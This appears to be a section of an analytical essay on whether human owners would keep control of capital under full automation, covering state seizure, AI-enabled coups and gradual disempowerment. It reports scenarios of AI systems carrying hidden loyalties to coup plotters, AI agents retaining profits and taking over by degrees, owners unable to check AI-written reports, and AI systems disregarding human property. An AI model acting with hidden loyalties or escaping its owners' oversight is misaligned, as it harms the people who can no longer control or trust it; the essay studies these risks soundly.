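Owning a company means holding a legal claim that courts, police and managers have to respect. A government can stop honouring its own billionaires' claims, as Western governments did with Russia's when they froze its reserves. Today most big owners also run firms, pick investments, or employ skilled people who might leave if somebody else took over. Under full automation, they would have only the legal claim.

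Trammell and Patel leave aside whether owners would keep control. They want to explore what follows from "Piketty's model" once capital drives growth. Both the model and their forecast that nearly everything would go to the most patient rich families depend on property law surviving. If it doesn't, a government, a few conspirators or the AI systems might end up controlling the machines.

### A government takes the machines

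Borretti argues that the state would push the owners aside. He pictures an automated economy as a pyramid, with machines doing the work at the bottom, the state at the top, and a thin layer of owners in between who don't work, fight or govern. In his scenario, a state fighting a war for survival wants the owners' factories and planes. When the owners sue, the state arrests them and replaces their names on the share register. The AI running the arms company keeps building missiles under a new board of generals and members of Congress.

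A government can lose money by seizing a company if the skilled staff leave. Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year and pays $30 million of it in tax. If the government takes the firm and profit falls by 80 percent because the engineers and managers leave, the government collects only $20 million a year. If machines run the firm and profit doesn't fall, it collects the whole $100 million.

History partly supports this reasoning. When Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, the British technicians left and foreign companies refused to buy the oil. Output fell from over 600,000 barrels a day to about 20,000. Obedient machines would have replaced the technicians but not the customers. When Henry VIII closed England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540, the tenants went on farming for new landlords. Within about twenty years the Crown had sold most of the land, largely to pay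 for wars.

Russia is now seizing property to pay for a war. The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026) reports the seizure of assets worth 550 billion rubles linked to a jailed billionaire, Vadim Moshkovich. Loyalty to the Kremlin no longer protects business owners, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in NV's *No one is safe* (2026). The pace may have slowed. According to a law firm's count in Kommersant's *Активы пошли другим путем* ("Assets took another route", 2026), the value of seized assets fell by half, to 980 billion rubles in the first eight months of 2026.

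Over 90 percent of the seized assets go to state corporations or old friends of Vladimir Putin, according to the Ukrainian news site iPress, which cites the same Journal article. Russia is therefore an example of owners losing everything without concentrated wealth breaking up.

Borretti expects readers to object that the rich already control the state, and he calls this the crux of the disagreement. He thinks they have much less political power than people suppose, because they have no army and would have no economic value after full automation. But American owners have regained property that the government seized in wartime. In 1944 soldiers carried the head of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his office after he defied a wartime labour order, and the company got its business back after the war. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the steel mills, and the Supreme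 Court made him return them eight weeks later.

Neither war threatened to destroy the United States, and in both the government needed people to run the stores and mills. These cases therefore can't show whether the law or their own usefulness protected the owners. Even if owners controlled an automated state, one group of them could use it to seize another's property.

A second reply is that seizing anyone's property frightens every other owner. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi asks why the other 49 states don't take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for every American outside Alaska. They could amend the constitution, and Alaska couldn't win a war against them. He thinks the main reason is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would collapse. He cites Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised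 industry and requisitioned crops, though a civil war did much of the damage.

Seizing capital can eventually reduce a government's revenue, even if it doesn't need workers, because the remaining owners may fear further seizures and invest less. Suppose a government takes 30 percent of a $100 billion economy in tax, and the economy grows by 18 percent a year. It seizes a tenth of all capital and now collects $37 billion a year instead of $30 billion, but the remaining owners invest less and growth slows to 12 percent. After about four years, the government is collecting less than it would have without the seizure.

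A government that seized everything would avoid this problem, because it would have no domestic owners left to reassure and could decide for itself how much to reinvest. The need to reassure investors therefore protects owners well against occasional seizures but only weakly against a complete takeover. Rival countries would strengthen this protection a little, since a government that traded with them or wanted their capital would still care about its reputation.

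### A small group takes the state

The people who run a government could lose control of it too. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how a head of state, military officers or the executives of an AI company could use AI to seize power. Coups now need many helpers, any of whom could give the plot away. If each has a 1 percent chance of doing so, a plot with ten helpers has about a 90 percent chance of staying secret, while a plot with 1,000 has almost none.

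Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways that AI could replace the helpers:

- Leaders could install AI systems that obey them personally, whatever the law requires.
- Somebody could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people then use, including the army.
- A few people could have sole access to much better systems for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Hidden loyalty in AI systems is the biggest difference from past coups. In April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers, and President de Gaulle went on the radio to tell soldiers to disobey them. Many conscripts did, and the coup collapsed within days. Copies of one AI system would all have the same hidden loyalty, so a broadcast could not win back an AI army, and one act of tampering could be enough to take control of all of it.

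Nobody has carried out a coup this way, and ordinary coups are rare in rich democracies. The argument also depends on armies handing over weapons to machines before anyone can check the machines' loyalties. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to audit the systems for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most capable ones. Most owners would have as much reason as anyone else to support these rules, because whoever seized the state could take their property too. The exceptions are owners who expect to give the orders themselves, such as founders who have kept control of an AI company.

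### AI systems take over by degrees

Owners could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares them to the landed aristocracy. When the Industrial Revolution began, aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the political system, and industry needed enormous investment. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force, and in many countries this happened without violence.

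Millidge thinks landowners lost out because factories replaced land as the valuable kind of capital, and most of the growth went to new firms they didn't own. A landlord knew what a field would yield and could charge a farmer nearly all of it in rent. He didn't know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept most of the gain. Owners who financed independent AI agents would likewise be unable to tell what each venture was worth, so the agents would keep some of the profit and could reinvest it.

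Small losses of capital to AI agents matter because they compound. Suppose people own all capital at first, all of it grows by 18 percent a year, and AI agents end up with a tenth of each year's gain on people's capital. People's capital then grows by 16.2 percent a year, and after about 45 years they own half of the total. If AI agents get half of the gain, which is about what Millidge thinks new entrants take today, people's share falls to half in about nine years. If AI agents get only 1 percent of the gain, it takes about 450 years.

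Capital would pass from human owners to AI systems only if those systems could keep what they earn. If they only hold property on somebody's behalf, the gains go to other people, such as founders, and capital stays in human hands. Millidge accepts that companies have little commercial reason to build fully independent agents, and he would prohibit such agents. Zvi doubts that this is a comfortable solution. He thinks AI systems would find it very difficult to trade without property rights, and would end up with all the capital if they had them.

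Owners could lose control of their companies before they lose ownership. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and Millidge expects the gap to widen when the managers are AI systems that think faster and deal mostly with one another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that owners would give up control because a firm whose owner insists on checking decisions falls behind rivals that don't check. Even an owner who reviewed a hundred decisions a day would see only one in 100,000 if the firm made ten million.

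After that, she learns about the firm from reports by the systems she is supposed to supervise, and she has to ask another AI if she wants a second opinion. She can still dismiss the management, but she has no good way to tell whether she should. Borretti thinks heads of government would end up in the same position, choosing from lists of options written by AI systems that could already predict their choices better than they could themselves.

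People who own index funds know almost nothing about the companies they own, but they still get their dividends because they can rely on auditors, courts and large shareholders to notice fraud. In an automated economy those watchers would mostly be AI systems too, so an owner's ignorance would be disastrous unless those systems served her faithfully.

Kulveit and colleagues think faithful AI systems wouldn't be enough to keep owners in control, because each system could follow its instructions while the economy as a whole stopped serving people. Suppose every investor tells an AI to earn the highest return, and the best returns come from building data centres for other AI firms. Farmland then becomes more expensive, and so does food, although nobody asked for that. An owner could order her AI to buy a farm, but if her share of all wealth had become tiny, that would have little effect on what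 the economy produced.

The comparison with aristocrats is weaker than it looks. A reader of Millidge's essay on the forum LessWrong replied that aristocrats were individuals, not a class with one interest, and that some became industrialists and did very well. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's richest men until about 1880, a century after the first cotton mills. Aristocrats also lost out to people who wanted to get rich themselves. Machines with no desires of their own wouldn't compete with their owners in that way.

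Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario of gradual disempowerment includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People in the scenario slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas historically they have organised against technologies and redirected them. American voters' rejection of data centres in 2026 is a small example. His criticism makes an uninterrupted slide seem less likely, but Kulveit and colleagues can reply that people who depend on AI for income, news and legal advice will find it harder to organise. They also warn that state support for people whom the economy no longer needs could backfire, because the state would gain power over them just as it stopped depending on their taxes.

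### Why AI systems might respect property

Assadi thinks AI systems would have the same reason to respect human property as the other 49 states have to respect Alaska's. If a group of them robbed humans, each would have to wonder whether it would be robbed next. This reason would hold even if people had no useful skills and lived entirely on their investments. He therefore proposes giving AI systems property rights, so that they too would have something to lose if the law broke down.

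Assadi says the argument fails if one AI becomes so powerful that it doesn't need anyone's trust, if AI systems cooperate so well that they no longer need property rights among themselves, or if they can agree to respect only one another's property. He thinks a gradual transition makes these outcomes less likely, because AI systems would spend years working inside human institutions. He contrasts this with nineteenth-century Tasmania, where settlers suddenly met a much less technologically advanced people and took everything.

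*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems could easily respect one another's property rights without respecting those of humans, just as a farmer who takes a hen's eggs gives his neighbours no reason to think he will steal from them. It also imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and argues that we could expect humans to take control soon, even if we couldn't predict exactly when.

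The mouse analogy fits fairly well for AI systems that have their own aims and far exceed human abilities, but it fits poorly for systems that want to obey the law, because the humans in the city have no wish to obey mice. The hen is a stronger example because it shows that people can be scrupulous with one another and ruthless to those outside the group. Assadi's argument is good for the years when humans and AI systems own companies together, but it gets weaker as human owners become easier to single out.

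Two related arguments depend on human work. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses a model to argue that even a selfish superintelligence would stop short of taking everything. If people could flee to a rival AI, competition would restrain it, and if they couldn't, it would still benefit from what they produced. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Goldstein and Salib, proposes giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that both sides would gain more from trade than from conflict. But Assadi points out that this proposal assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour. Both arguments would therefore be much weaker under full automation, when owners would need the protection they describe.

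Designers could instead try to build AIs that follow the law. Borretti's AI accepts its new directors without asking how they took over, but a law-abiding one would check whether a court or legislature had approved the change. It would refuse to help a general who seized a factory or to hide a company's accounts from its owners. This is the best protection against a coup, provided the training works and nobody has tampered with the AI. It doesn't protect owners from lawful nationalisation, and a ruler who controlled the legislature could make almost any seizure legal.

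### Better and worse than the dystopia

A democracy that took over the machines and shared the proceeds would make the dystopia thesis false. In the hundred-household example, equal shares would give every household $300,000 a year after automation, instead of the $15,000 a poorer one received. That income would be secure as long as voters really controlled the government, and the thesis already depended on whether they would.

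If one ruler or a small group took the machines, the order would stop being capitalist, but most of the prediction would come true. A few people would command nearly everything, everyone else would be insecure, and the regime might last. In the earlier illustration of revolt, a regime with a machine army could keep the peace by handing over 0.6 percent of output, or about $1,800 per household. For most people, a single ruler would probably be worse than the capitalist dystopia. Private owners might be no more generous, but there would be several of them, so someone who offended one could turn to another, and people who had a few shares would keep them.

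The thesis requires human owners to stay in charge, so rule by AI systems would also make it false. Millidge thinks nearly everyone might still live far better than today while humanity's share of the economy shrank towards nothing. Whether they would depends on how people divide that share. Suppose the hundred households' economy grew a thousandfold, to $10 billion a year, and humans kept 1 percent of it, divided in proportion to the capital each household started with. Their total income would be ten times what it was before automation. A household in the top ten would receive $7 million, but one in the poorer half would receive $50,000, less than the $66,750 it had when its members worked.

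Kulveit and colleagues also describe a worse case, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI firms would outbid them for land and energy, and the supply chains that feed and house them would close because serving them was no longer profitable. They think this could end in human extinction. It would be worse than the dystopia for everyone, including the owners, because even a capitalist oligarchy would have to keep farms and power stations running for its own members.
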